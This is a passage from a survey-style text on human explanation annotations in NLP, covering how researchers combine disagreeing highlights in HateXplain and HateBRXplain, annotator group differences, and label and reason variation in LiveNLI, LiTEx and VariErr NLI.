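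The checkers may have let debatable marks stand. When Mihaila compared the chosen instructions with human highlights for sentiment, the model's precision was 0.58, so people had left about four in ten of its marked words unmarked. Two checkers who corrected such drafts freely would have had many borderline words to disagree about, yet their agreement was high (alpha = 0.84). Another possible explanation is that both deleted the same words, since short sentences with words like "terrible" leave less room for disagreement than hate speech does.

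Having people check draft highlights may produce better highlights than having tired crowd workers mark the text from scratch, and Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend editing for that reason. A checked highlight is evidence that a person found the marks acceptable, which is close to what plausibility means. Like the machine-proposed image masks in *VIGOR*, it doesn't show what the person would have marked without a draft.

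The draft can also favour particular methods. Mihaila used the highlights to train and test ExpNet, a small network that learns to predict human highlights from a model's attention weights. On sentiment, ExpNet had an F1 of 0.398, compared with 0.350 for the best established method. However, part of its training data came from the same language model that had drafted the test highlights. This can't fully explain its lead, because ExpNet also scored higher on HateXplain's human highlights, with 0.473 against 0.396. Researchers could measure the draft's influence by having people mark some of the texts before seeing the draft, or by giving two checkers different drafts of the same text.

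## HateXplain: combining highlights from annotators who disagree

When annotators each highlight a text from scratch, they rarely choose exactly the same words. Researchers who want a single reference must decide what to do with the words that only some annotators marked. Much of the research on this problem uses HateXplain, a dataset of social-media posts.

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, a smaller social network. Three workers on Mechanical Turk classified each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority decided the label. The researchers excluded from their analysis 919 posts for which the three workers each chose a different class. If the majority label was hateful or offensive, two or three people highlighted the words that could justify it. The researchers tried to give this task to the people who had labelled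 the post, but that wasn't always possible, so some annotators were justifying a label that other people had chosen. Annotators highlighted about 5.5 words per post, and the average post has 23 words.

*HateBRXplain* (Salles, Vargas and Benevenuto, 2025) is a Portuguese counterpart to HateXplain, with 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. Two experts labelled each comment as offensive or not, and two annotators marked highlights in the 3,500 offensive ones.

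Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, report agreement on labels and on highlights separately:

| | Labels (alpha) | Highlights (alpha) | Highlights (intersection over union) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| HateBRXplain | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

HateXplain's annotators seem to agree slightly more on which words to highlight than on the label, but the two alphas cover different sets of posts, because only posts that a majority called hateful or offensive have highlights. HateBRXplain's higher agreement could come from its expert annotators, from having two classes instead of three, or from the comments themselves.

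A third figure for HateXplain, 0.46, almost certainly measures agreement on labels. In the original paper, Mathew and colleagues report it while describing how workers labelled the posts, before they discuss highlights. It is easy to misread because Mihaila lists it next to highlight agreement for two other datasets. HateXplain's 0.49 is the figure to compare with highlight agreement in other datasets.

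### Four references from three highlights

An invented post with the label "offensive" reads, "Stuck behind cyclists again this morning. Selfish idiots, they will never learn." Annotator C marks the insult, "Selfish idiots". D marks the insult and its target, "cyclists". E marks "idiots, they will never learn".

A researcher can keep every word that any annotator marked (the union), only the words that all of them marked (the intersection), or the words that more than half marked (a majority vote). The researcher can also weight each word by the share of annotators who marked it, as in the weighted image masks. "Idiots" then has a weight of 1, "Selfish" has 2/3, and "cyclists", "they", "will", "never" and "learn" have 1/3 each.

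Suppose a machine highlights "cyclists" and "idiots". F1 is also twice the overlap of two highlights divided by their combined size, which works with fractions. Against the shares, the overlap is 1/3 + 1 = 4/3. The machine highlight has a size of 2 and the shares add up to 10/3, so F1 is (8/3) / (16/3) = 0.50. The last column scores a second, longer machine highlight.

| Reference | Words in it | "cyclists", "idiots" | "Selfish idiots, they will never learn" |
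|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 1 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Majority vote (identical to C) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shares | 7, weighted | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Union | 7 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| D alone | 3 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| E alone | 5 | 0.29 | 0.91 |

The short highlight scores from 0.29 to 0.80, depending on how the annotators' highlights are combined. It scores clearly higher than the long one against the intersection, the same against the majority vote and much lower against the union.

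Mathew and colleagues use ERASER's more-than-half rule in one of their scores and accept a match with any one human highlight. Applied to whole highlights, this rule would accept both machine highlights, the short one because it matches D and the long one because it matches E. It would accept neither if the majority vote were the only reference.

### How researchers combine highlights in practice

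Many studies combine human highlights by majority vote on each word. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (2023) does this, then gives the machine highlight the same number of words as the combined human one. How the human highlights are combined therefore also affects the machine highlight. In the post about cyclists, a saliency method would mark two words if the reference were the majority vote, but seven if it were the union.

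A voting rule can also be stricter for some posts than for others, because each HateXplain post has highlights from two or three people. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir et al., 2025) keeps a word if at least half of the people who highlighted the post marked it. That takes two people out of three but only one out of two, so for posts with two people the rule produces the union of their highlights. If the rule required more than half, it would produce the intersection for those posts.

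*CAVES* (2022), which presents a dataset of tweets about COVID vaccines, uses the union because the intersection seemed to lose too much information in the roughly 100 tweets examined. It combines only highlights from annotators who chose the same label, whereas a combined reference in HateXplain can mix reasons for different labels. Muscato and colleagues show a post attacking people who support immigration. Two annotators called it hate speech and marked mostly words for groups, such as "islamic" and "progressives". The third called it offensive and was the only one to mark "idiot". That word is evidence that the post is offensive but little evidence that it attacks people for their identity, so leaving it out is reasonable if the reference is meant to justify "hate speech".

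Mathew and colleagues themselves used the shares to train models. They wanted a model's attention weights, which add up to 1, to resemble the human highlights, so they converted each word's share sᵢ into a weight that also adds up to 1 over the post:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)

The temperature, τ, controls how strongly the weights favour words that many people marked. For the post about cyclists, τ = 1 gives "idiots" a weight of 0.16 and each unmarked word 0.06, so the highlight barely stands out. With τ = 0.2, "idiots" gets 0.71, "Selfish" 0.13 and each word with a single vote about 0.03. The researchers chose τ by testing values on a separate part of the data, so the weight of words marked by only a minority of annotators depended on how well the model performed rather than on a judgement about how much those words should matter.

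Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, compared the union and the intersection of HateXplain's highlights. When given only the highlighted words, all four models they tested kept more of their confidence with the union. Training models to attend to the highlighted words also mostly helped more with the union. They conclude that disputed words carry useful information, at least for hate speech. Part of the union's advantage may come from its length, though, because it is never shorter than the intersection, and a longer highlight would tend to preserve more of a model's confidence even if the extra words were poorly chosen.

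### Hard, intermediate and soft references

Muscato and colleagues compared a wider range of references. Their *hard* reference is the majority vote on each word, and their *soft* reference is the share of annotators who marked it. They also used three *intermediate* references: the union of the annotators' highlights, a random sample of words, and the whole text.

They trained BERT models, one for each language, with two existing methods. Masked rationale prediction (MRP) first trains a model to fill in hidden parts of the human highlights, then to classify posts. Supervised rational attention (SRA), the method of Eilertsen and colleagues, trains a model to classify posts while rewarding it for attending to the highlighted words. They then compared the models' attention with human highlights. In the table, "overlap" is an F1 score based on intersection over union, and "ranking" is higher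 when the model ranks highlighted words above the others. The soft rows show the best of the reported versions.

| Method and training reference | HateXplain: overlap | HateXplain: ranking | HateBRXplain: overlap | HateBRXplain: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRP, majority vote | 0.141 | 0.745 | 0.447 | 0.607 |
| MRP, union | 0.495 | 0.239 | 0.356 | 0.502 |
| MRP, soft | 0.498 | 0.435 | 0.465 | 0.578 |
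| SRA, majority vote | 0.539 | 0.753 | 0.716 | 0.831 |
| SRA, union | 0.484 | 0.764 | 0.321 | 0.763 |
| SRA, random words | 0.557 | 0.681 | 0.373 | 0.694 |
| SRA, soft | 0.530 | 0.798 | 0.429 | 0.814 |

Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer references generally lead to better results, but the table supports this only in places. On HateXplain, the soft reference gave SRA its best ranking score but lowered MRP's. On HateBRXplain, where annotators agree more, SRA did best with the majority vote on both measures. A model that learned from randomly sampled words had the highest overlap on HateXplain, so a lead of a few hundredths in overlap is weak evidence that one reference is better than another. The researchers also used a single random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

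In the abstract of the version published in October 2026, Muscato and colleagues write more cautiously that intermediate and soft references "better capture variation" in labels and highlights. One of their scores measures how closely a model's predicted probabilities match the spread of the annotators' labels. With SRA on HateXplain, it rose from 0.644 for the hard reference to 0.692 for the union and 0.694 for the soft reference. With MRP, it fell from 0.688 to 0.668 and 0.655. The soft versions replaced both the majority labels and the majority highlights, so their results can't show the effect of the highlights alone.

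Five people also rated highlights from a soft SRA model for 40 posts, and their ratings agreed little. For a sexist joke about girls joining the Boy Scouts, their ratings of how much sense the highlight made ranged from 1 to 4 out of 5. They saw no highlights from a model with hard training, so the study doesn't show which model's highlights people prefer.

### Whose highlights the models match

If annotators' highlights differ by age or ethnicity, a majority vote could favour some groups over others. To test whether they differ, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, recruited six groups: Black, Latino and White annotators, each either under 36 or over 37 years old. The items were 480 customer reviews from the dataset DynaSent, 263 film-review sentences from SST-2 and 500 questions from CoS-E. The 744 people who remained after exclusions each chose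 labels for about ten items and highlighted the evidence for each label. To keep disagreement about labels out of the comparison, the researchers analysed only the items on which all six groups had chosen the same label, between 152 and 209 per dataset.

Even on these items, F1 between two groups was only 0.60 to 0.67 on the customer reviews, 0.52 to 0.64 on the film reviews and 0.41 to 0.52 on the common-sense questions. Averaged over the three datasets, White annotators agreed most with the other groups (0.58) and young Black annotators agreed least (0.54).

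These differences between groups are small, and the design makes them hard to interpret. Each item had only one annotator from each group, so nobody can check whether two young Black annotators would have agreed with each other more than with the other annotators. Some of the gap may come from differences between individuals. The researchers also replaced the many people recruited as Latino who described themselves as White in the survey, which made the groups more clear-cut than the population they came from.

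Jakobsen and colleagues then compared the groups with 16 language models, using two explanation methods. Attention rollout traces attention through the model's layers. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the model to the words. For each group, the models could mark as large a share of the text as that group had marked on average, so groups with longer highlights had no built-in advantage.

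On the two sentiment datasets, the models matched older annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, except on the film reviews, where they matched young White annotators better than older White ones. On the common-sense questions, the groups hardly differed. With LRP, the average F1 between a model and a group was 0.29, and the gap between a model's best-matched and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054. A model that predicted a group's labels well did not necessarily match its highlights well, so comparing accuracy alone could miss such a gap.

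The researchers had expected larger models to match people better. Larger models did tend to be more accurate, but their agreement with human highlights often went down:

| Correlation of model size with F1 | DynaSent | SST-2 | CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| LRP | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

This resembles the declining agreement between people and the most accurate image networks. But on CoS-E, with the same models and human highlights, the correlation between model size and agreement was negative for one explanation method and positive for the other. Both results can't describe how larger models use the text, so the link with size depends at least partly on the explanation method. The study also treats each model's scores for the six groups as separate data points, which makes the correlations look more certain than 16 models can justify. All 16 are older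 and far smaller than current language models. Model size made no difference to fairness, measured by the gaps between groups.

### Keeping every highlight or combining them

The ethical argument for keeping every highlight is strongest for hate speech. Muscato and colleagues point out that marginalized communities suffer most from both hateful posts and the errors of automated moderation, and that a majority view can exclude the judgments of the people best placed to notice subtle harm. If two annotators overlook a coded insult and the third highlights it, a majority vote removes that highlight from the reference, and a model that finds the insult is scored lower for it.

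Separate highlights also allow research that a combined reference rules out. Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026), in *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, trained models to write the explanation that a particular annotator would give. They used free-text explanations from four annotators, who had each written more than 450. Their models matched some annotators more closely than others. For one of the two models, similarity in meaning to the annotator's own explanations ranged from 45.8 to 59.6 out of 100, a difference that an average over all four would have hidden. The approach needs many explanations from each person, so it would be hard to apply to data like that of Jakobsen and colleagues, where each annotator saw about ten items.

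A single reference is useful for training because a model needs a definite target. Eilertsen and colleagues show that a simple majority vote can serve as that target. A standard BERT model had an overlap score of 0.130 with HateXplain's human highlights, and training its attention on the majority vote raised this to 0.539 with no loss of accuracy. A single reference also makes it easier for a benchmark to rank methods, because everyone can calculate one score in the same way.

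Voting also removes careless marks, such as those of the crowd workers whom Chiang and Lee screened out, whereas a union keeps them. A share of 1/3 could mean that the one person who marked the word was careless, or that they saw something the others missed. With only two or three annotators per post, this uncertainty affects a large part of any soft reference.

Researchers don't have to decide how to combine highlights when they collect the data. Kamp and colleagues could build both a union and an intersection because HateXplain's individual highlights were still available; they couldn't have recovered those highlights from a published majority vote. Benchmark creators can therefore release all the highlights and still name one combined reference for the main score. Also reporting the average score against individual annotators would show how much the main score depends on how the highlights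 were combined.

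## LiveNLI: the same label for different reasons

Keeping every annotator's highlight preserves what each person marked, but not why. Some highlights may also be guesses, because annotators who explain a label they were given, as all of e-SNLI's did, may not agree with it.

For *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe collected LiveNLI, a dataset in which people explain only labels they chose themselves. They call such explanations ecologically valid, a term psychologists usually use more broadly for studies whose conditions resemble real life. Annotators presumably believe the labels they chose, but they may still be wrong about why they chose them.

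An earlier version of the paper, *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* (2023), gives a second reason to avoid given labels. If competent people disagree about a label, a dataset that explains only the recorded label leaves out everyone who would have defended a different one.

### How 48 people explained 122 sentence pairs

Jiang and colleagues took 122 sentence pairs from MNLI, an NLI dataset with more varied sentences than SNLI's image captions. Five people had originally labeled each pair, and they had disagreed on most of them. The most common label got only two votes on 60 of the pairs and three votes on another 50. The remaining 12 had been unanimous, and the researchers planned to use them to catch inattentive annotators.

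The 48 annotators, all native English speakers, read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second was most likely true, most likely false, or could be either, given the first. They could choose more than one answer. They then explained every answer they chose and highlighted the most relevant words. The instructions were to add new information and to avoid formulas such as "Just because X doesn't mean Y", which e-SNLI's researchers had to find and replace afterwards. Each pair received at least ten responses. The resulting 1,415 explanations are, on average, about twice as long as e-SNLI's.

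The 12 unanimous pairs didn't work as an attention check, because people disagreed about them too and gave sensible reasons. In one pair, the premise is that a museum displays the original wax models of some river gods, and the hypothesis is that thousands of people come to see them. All five original annotators had chosen "neutral". In LiveNLI, "neutral" received 73% of the weight and "entailment" 23%. One annotator reasoned that museums attract many people, so thousands probably see the models.

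Annotators chose a single label in 83% of responses, so most of the disagreement arose between people who each had a clear view, not because individuals couldn't decide.

### Two sentence pairs in detail

In one pair, the premise is that most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos, who argues that only air strikes would be politically acceptable. The hypothesis is that he has a very large following among pundits because of this stance. "Entailment" received 40% of the weight, and the other two labels received 30% each. Four of the responses show why:

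| Question the annotator answered | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is the following very large? | entailment | "Most pundits" could mean a very large following. |
| Is the following very large? | neutral | "Most pundits" could be two out of three. |
| Is his stance the cause? | neutral | He may have a following for some other reason. |
| Is his stance the cause? | contradiction | Nobody gains a large following overnight from one event. |

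The first and fourth annotators both accept that Stephanopoulos might have a large following, but they chose opposite labels because they were judging different claims. Linguists call the question a sentence addresses its "question under discussion". Jiang and colleagues found that annotators had different questions in mind for 28 of the 122 pairs. The table also contains two "neutral" labels with different reasons, although the second annotator added that pundits might follow Stephanopoulos for reasons other than air strikes.

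The other pair is a clearer case of agreement on the label but not on the reason. The premise is that the speaker gets sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." One annotator chose "contradiction" because the speaker is sick of winter, not summer. Another chose "contradiction" because someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer, when everything is alive. (A third chose "neutral", since a person can complain about both seasons.)

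The two reasons for "contradiction" depend on different evidence. If the speaker also mentioned hating the heat, the second annotator would have to reconsider, but the mismatch between winter and summer that the first annotator noticed would remain.

Jiang and colleagues call this within-label variation and found it in 16 of the 122 pairs, or about 13%. They counted two explanations as different if they were about different parts of the sentences or relied on different assumptions.

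Highlights don't reliably show such differences. In LiveNLI, agreement on which words to highlight was low (an average alpha of 0.22) and only slightly higher among people who had chosen the same label (0.25 to 0.31). Part of the disagreement may come from the web page, which let people drag the cursor over whole clauses. But people can also highlight the same words to justify different labels. In one pair, the premise describes a manipulator's metaphor and the hypothesis calls it a simile. Three annotators highlighted only "metaphor" and "simile", and each chose a different label. One thought all metaphors are similes, another thought the manipulator could have created a simile too, and the third thought metaphors and similes are different figures of speech.

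### LiTEx: eight kinds of reason

Comparing reasons across thousands of explanations requires a way to sort them. *LiTEx* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes eight categories. Explanations in the first six categories in the table rely on the text, and those in the last two rely on knowledge of the world. The examples come from e-SNLI, and some are shortened.

| Category | What the explanation relies on | Example |
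|---|---|---|
| Coreference | two expressions for the same person or thing | "The person biking in the hypothesis is the naked man." |
| Syntactic | a different sentence structure with the same meaning | "The women were walking downtown" rephrases the premise. |
| Semantic | how the meanings of words are related | "A red plaid hat is a specific type of hat." |
| Pragmatic | something implied but not stated | A girl who takes off her shoes becomes barefoot. |
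| Absence of mention | information that the premise doesn't give | "It does not say anything about there being a lake." |
| Logical structure conflict | logical limits on what can be true together | "Three is not two." |
| Factual knowledge | everyday facts | "Not all houses have swimming pools." |
| Inferential knowledge | social norms, expectations and typical causes | A girl in a blue dress need not be a flower girl. |

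Two trained annotators applied the scheme to the same 201 explanations and reached a high Cohen's kappa of 0.862. They agreed best on the pragmatic, absence-of-mention and logical categories. Factual knowledge was the hardest category, partly because it is easy to confuse with inferential knowledge. The sample contained no coreference explanations, so the kappa does not measure how reliably people recognize those.

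One of the two had already categorized the explanations for 1,002 other e-SNLI pairs, three per pair. For 613 pairs (61.2%), the explanations fell into more than one category. This was most common for entailment pairs (78%) and least common for neutral pairs (48%). The researchers had split some long explanations into parts, so one person's explanation could fall into two categories. But splitting added only 102 explanations, so at least 51% of the pairs would still have more than one category without it.

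The 61% here and the 13% in LiveNLI are counts of different things, so the gap doesn't mean that e-SNLI's workers reasoned in more varied ways. Jiang and colleagues counted only "very different explanations", whereas here a slight difference can change an explanation's category. For example, the statement that a man can't be both tall and short would count as a logical conflict, but the statement that tall and short are not the same would count as semantic, though two people who wrote these sentences probably had the same thing in mind. The measured amount of within-label variation therefore depends on how finely researchers divide reasons.

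One e-SNLI pair has a larger difference. The premise is that a man in an Alaska sweatshirt stands behind a counter, and the hypothesis is that he is wearing a tank top. Two annotators marked "sweatshirt" and "tank top" as the reason for "contradiction". One explained that people don't wear the two together, and the other that Alaska is too cold for tank tops. A machine that highlighted the same two words would get a perfect score against either person without anyone knowing which reason, if either, it had captured. (The second reason is also a poor one, because people wear Alaska sweatshirts in other places.)

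People agree much more about which words to highlight when they are given the reason for a label. In *LiTEx*, two annotators received 201 e-SNLI pairs with the label and a written explanation, and marked the words that supported the explanation. Their highlights had an intersection over union of 0.889 with each other, compared with 0.659 and 0.712 with the original e-SNLI highlights. Some of the disagreement between highlights in other datasets may therefore come from annotators having different reasons for the same label.

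### Similar reasons for different labels

People can also give similar reasons for different labels. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, applied the eight categories to LiveNLI and to VariErr NLI, a dataset in which four people chose and explained labels for 500 MNLI pairs. Two annotators again largely agreed on the categories, with a kappa of about 0.8 on each dataset.

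In one LiveNLI example, the premise describes an author who began with hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and the hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. One annotator chose "neutral" because the premise gives no information about whether they were realistic. Another chose "contradiction" because the premise doesn't state that they were unrealistic. Both noticed the same missing information but disagreed about which label it calls for. From the labels alone, they would seem to disagree about the hunches themselves.

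Explanations in the same category can be less similar than the category suggests, though. In another example, the premise is that a woman is preparing dinner and the hypothesis is that she is making dessert. Both annotators' explanations count as absence of mention. But the one who chose "neutral" wrote that dessert isn't ruled out, while the one who chose "contradiction" added that dessert is a different kind of food, which could explain why their labels differ.

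Hong and colleagues compared the four LiveNLI annotators who had the most sentence pairs in common. Two of their explanations fell into the same category 62% of the time when all four chose the same label, and 54% of the time when they used all three labels. In VariErr NLI, the figures were 76% and 50%, so agreement on the label predicted agreement on the reason better in that dataset.

In both datasets, two people's giving the same kind of reason predicted matching labels better than matching labels predicted the same kind of reason. Hong and colleagues conclude that reasons are the main source of variation. The scheme probably contributes to this result, because it has eight categories of reason for only three labels, and some categories almost determine the label. Absence of mention, for instance, mostly goes with "neutral".

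Individual annotators also prefer certain kinds of reason. LiveNLI annotator w4 relied on inferential knowledge in 54% of explanations, and w8 in only 16%. In VariErr NLI, annotators' shares ranged from 12% to 30%.

These habits are hard to see in a single explanation but clear over many. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell which of VariErr NLI's four annotators had written an explanation and chosen its label. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. After the researchers reduced the influence of the sentence pair's content, a classifier was right 57.3% of the time from a single response and 96.4% from the average of 50 responses by the same person. The habits include wording as well as reasoning. For example, one annotator wrote the longest explanations, and another used the first person and words such as "may" the most.

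### The same people explain a caption and a photograph

The reason a person gives can change even when their label doesn't. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) used 225 SNLI pairs originally labelled "neutral". SNLI's premises are captions of photographs, so for each pair, the same five people could judge the hypothesis first against the caption and later against the photograph. They wrote a short explanation each time, which produced 2,250 responses from a pool of 21 annotators.

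Adding photographs to the captions increased disagreement for 85 pairs and reduced it for 63. For the caption "A man, a gun, and a dog", all five annotators chose "neutral" for the hypothesis that a hunter is posing with his dog. With the photograph, two stayed neutral, one chose "entailment" because the man was hunting, and two chose "contradiction" because he was shooting and not posing. The annotators judged different parts of the hypothesis, as they did in the Stephanopoulos example.

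Riedler and colleagues then examined the 170 pairs for which the amount or pattern of disagreement had changed. Each pair had five annotators, so in 850 cases the researchers could compare one person's explanation for the caption with their explanation for the photograph.

| From caption to photograph | Same reason | Different reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | 234 | 157 |
| Different label | 14 | 414 |

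In the other 31 cases, the explanations were too short or vague to classify. One researcher sorted all 850, and a second independently sorted 101 of them and agreed with the first on 89.1% (a kappa of 0.74).

When people kept their label and the comparison was clear, they changed their reason 40% of the time. For example, one annotator chose "contradiction" twice for a hypothesis about a girl learning a new program. The annotator chose it with the caption because she was playing instead of learning, and with the photograph because her parents weren't there. In one of the 14 cases where the label changed but the reason didn't, an annotator labeled the claim that a scene was in Colorado "neutral" because it could be, then "contradiction" because there was no evidence that it was.

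The 40% doesn't measure how consistent people are. A photograph contains different evidence from its caption, so a new reason may be appropriate. Nobody explained the same caption twice, and some people might have given a new reason if they had. The 170 pairs also exclude the 28 whose five labels had the same distribution both times, and the share could differ for those.

The result matters for datasets that reuse explanations written for a different kind of input. The version of e-SNLI with photographs, which *e-ViL* used to compare automatic measures with human ratings, takes most of its explanations from the caption version. Even where the label still fits the photograph, a person who had seen the photograph might have explained the label differently.

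### Scoring a machine when there are several good reasons

Suppose that 60% of people justify a label with reason A and 40% with reason B, and that both are good reasons. A machine explanation scores 1 if its reason matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. With three references, it scores 1 if it matches any of them. The average scores would be:

| Source of the explanation | One reference | Best of three references |
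|---|---|---|
| Machine that always gives reason A | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Machine that always gives reason B | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Another person | 0.52 | 0.88 |

With one reference, the second machine seems to be wrong more than half the time, although its reason is always good. The first machine scores higher than another person just by always giving the more common reason. Extra references shrink the gap between the machines but don't close it.

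Single references can plausibly be enough for ranking machines if many people wrote them and the machines vary their reasons roughly as people do, because differences in reasons should then average out over thousands of items. They do not average out if a few people with strong habits wrote most of the references. Suppose one machine always appeals to inferential knowledge and another always appeals to sentence structure. If w4 had written the references, the first machine would give the same kind of reason as the reference 54% of the time and the second 5%. If w8 had written them, the figures would be 16% and 22%, reversing the ranking.

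*LiTEx* scored each machine explanation against the most similar human one, which avoids penalizing a machine for choosing a less common reason. But this doesn't show whether the machine can produce the full range of human reasons. Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-3 on LiveNLI and found that its explanations showed less range than people's. For the Stephanopoulos pair, both of the GPT-3 explanations they print concern whether "most" means a large following, and neither considers why pundits follow him.

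To measure range, *LiTEx* had language models write several explanations per pair. It plotted these and the human explanations as points on a plane, with similar meanings close together, and drew a boundary around the model's points. When GPT-4o received only the sentence pair and the label, at least one human explanation lay inside the boundary for 21.6% of pairs. When it also received descriptions and examples of the eight categories, this rose to 56.1%. All the human explanations lay inside for only 10.7%. These figures are rough, because flattening meanings onto a plane distorts distances, and a model can enclose more human points by scattering its own explanations more widely.

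More references would make either approach fairer, but it isn't clear how many are enough. In LiveNLI, the variety of words in the explanations levelled off after about five per label, which Jiang and colleagues suggest could be a good compromise between diversity and cost. But that measures only the variety of words, and five references could still miss less common reasons. If one person in ten would give a particular reason, five references would include it only 41% of the time.

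Adding references also adds mistakes. Jiang and colleagues found six responses in LiveNLI whose writers had misread the sentences, and a model that misread them the same way would score well against those responses. Camburu and colleagues found an error rate of nearly 10% in e-SNLI. If errors occur independently at that rate, about a quarter of pairs with three references would have at least one faulty reference. Researchers who accept a match with any reference therefore need a way to tell unusual reasons from mistaken ones.

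## VariErr NLI: telling a mistaken explanation from a different one

One way to tell an unusual reason from a mistaken one is to show the reason to its writer again some weeks later and ask whether it still makes sense. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset built around this idea, and "VariErr" is short for "variation versus error".

### Two rounds and one rule

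The annotators were three master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author. They annotated 500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, where 100 crowd workers had labelled each pair. In the first round, each annotator chose one or more of the three NLI labels for each pair and wrote a sentence to explain each choice. This took about 26 hours per person and produced 1,933 explanations.

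The second round began at least a month later. For every sentence pair, the same four people saw all the first-round explanations, including their own, without the writers' names. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, answering "yes", "no" or "I don't know". They made 7,732 judgments in total.

An explanation passes self-validation if its writer answers "yes", and peer validation if at least two of the other three annotators do. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of its explanations passes self-validation. The other labels are valid, and a sentence pair with several valid labels is a case of variation.

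In one pair, the premise is that the price of newspaper preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. The four annotators gave these reasons, some of them shortened here:

| Label | Writer | Explanation | Writer's verdict | Peers who said yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 4 | "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper." | no | 0 of 3 |
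| Neutral | 1 | The context mentions only how low the price may be. | yes | 3 of 3 |
| Neutral | 3 | The context doesn't give the maximum cost. | yes | 3 of 3 |
| Contradiction | 2 | "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5." | no | 2 of 3 |

"Entailment" has one explanation, and its writer rejected it, so the label is an error. "Neutral" is valid because both of its writers stood by their reason, and one would have been enough. "Contradiction" is also an error because its writer rejected the explanation, although two of three peers accepted it. The writer seems to have been right to change their mind, since a lowest price of 5 cents doesn't rule out a highest price of $5.

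Over the whole dataset, the two kinds of validation had these effects:

| | Before validation | After self-validation | After peer validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 1,933 | 1,712 | 1,601 |
| Labels, counted once per sentence pair | 878 | 749 | 642 |
| Labels per sentence pair | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Agreement on labels (alpha) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

So 129 of the 878 labels are errors, or about 15%. The rate is 25% for contradiction, 20% for entailment and only 6% for neutral. (The paper also reports that 188 sentence pairs were "self-identified as errors". That is more than the number of labels that fail the rule, so it probably counts every pair with at least one withdrawn explanation.)

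The rise in agreement is weaker evidence of quality than it looks. Peer validation deletes the explanations that other annotators dispute, so the labels that remain are bound to be less controversial.

### Can a writer withdraw a good reason or keep a bad one?

Annotators sometimes reject their own sound explanations or stand by mistaken ones, and one sentence pair seems to contain an example of each. The premise is "Students of human misery can savor its underlying sadness and futility", and the hypothesis is that these students will be delighted to see how sad it is. Annotator 1 chose "neutral" because it isn't clear whether they will be delighted. Two of three peers accepted this sensible reason, but annotator 1 later rejected it. Annotator 2 chose "entailment" because "can savor" implies "will be delighted", and stood by this reason although two of three peers rejected it.

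"Neutral" still counts as valid for this pair because annotator 3 had also chosen it and didn't withdraw. The rule applies to labels, so a valid label can have withdrawn explanations attached. Anyone using VariErr for reference explanations has to check the verdict on each explanation.

An explanation can also fail validation because its own writer is unsure of it. In a pair about Jesuits in Asia, annotator 2 justified "contradiction" by saying that the Jesuits did not try to expand their territory. All three peers said "yes", but annotator 2 answered "I don't know", so the explanation failed.

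Peers don't always catch a bad reason either. In another pair, the premise is that as "he" stepped across the threshold, Tommy brought a picture down with terrific force on "his" head. The hypothesis is that Tommy hurt his own head. The more natural reading is that Tommy hit someone who was coming through the door. But three annotators chose "entailment", stood by it, and accepted one another's explanations. Only annotator 4 objected. One of the three had also explained "neutral" by saying that the victim might be another man.

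Writers and peers disagree most about neutral labels. Either the writer or the peers rejected 153 neutral explanations. Peers rejected 92 of these while the writer still accepted them. Both rejected only 26.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, estimated how much the chance of withdrawing an explanation depends on the annotator and how much on the sentence pair. Nearly all of the variation was between annotators, with a standard deviation of 1.19 on the model's log-odds scale, compared with 0.05 between sentence pairs. By these estimates, a typical annotator withdraws about 7% of explanations, while annotators one standard deviation more or less inclined to withdraw do so for about 21% and 2%, respectively. Four annotators are too few to estimate this spread precisely, but it is clearly large.

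In a second model, which also covered judgments of other people's explanations, a "yes" depended strongly on who was judging (a standard deviation of 1.08) and on the sentence pair (0.97), but hardly at all on who had written the explanation (0.13). Annotators who often withdraw their own explanations are therefore probably strict judges in general, and not necessarily worse writers. If so, whether an explanation counts as an error or as variation could depend on how strict its writer is.

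Chew and colleagues also identified ambiguous sentence pairs from the annotation patterns. Labels on these pairs were far more likely to differ from the consensus, but writers were less likely to withdraw them, as one would expect if much of the disagreement is real variation. The researchers caution that stable differences between annotators don't prove that several readings are correct, since people can also share a bad shortcut.

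### Finding the errors without a second round

A second round is expensive, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether other information could identify the 129 errors. Each method they tested ranks all 878 labels from most to least suspicious. Average precision is higher when the errors are closer to the top.

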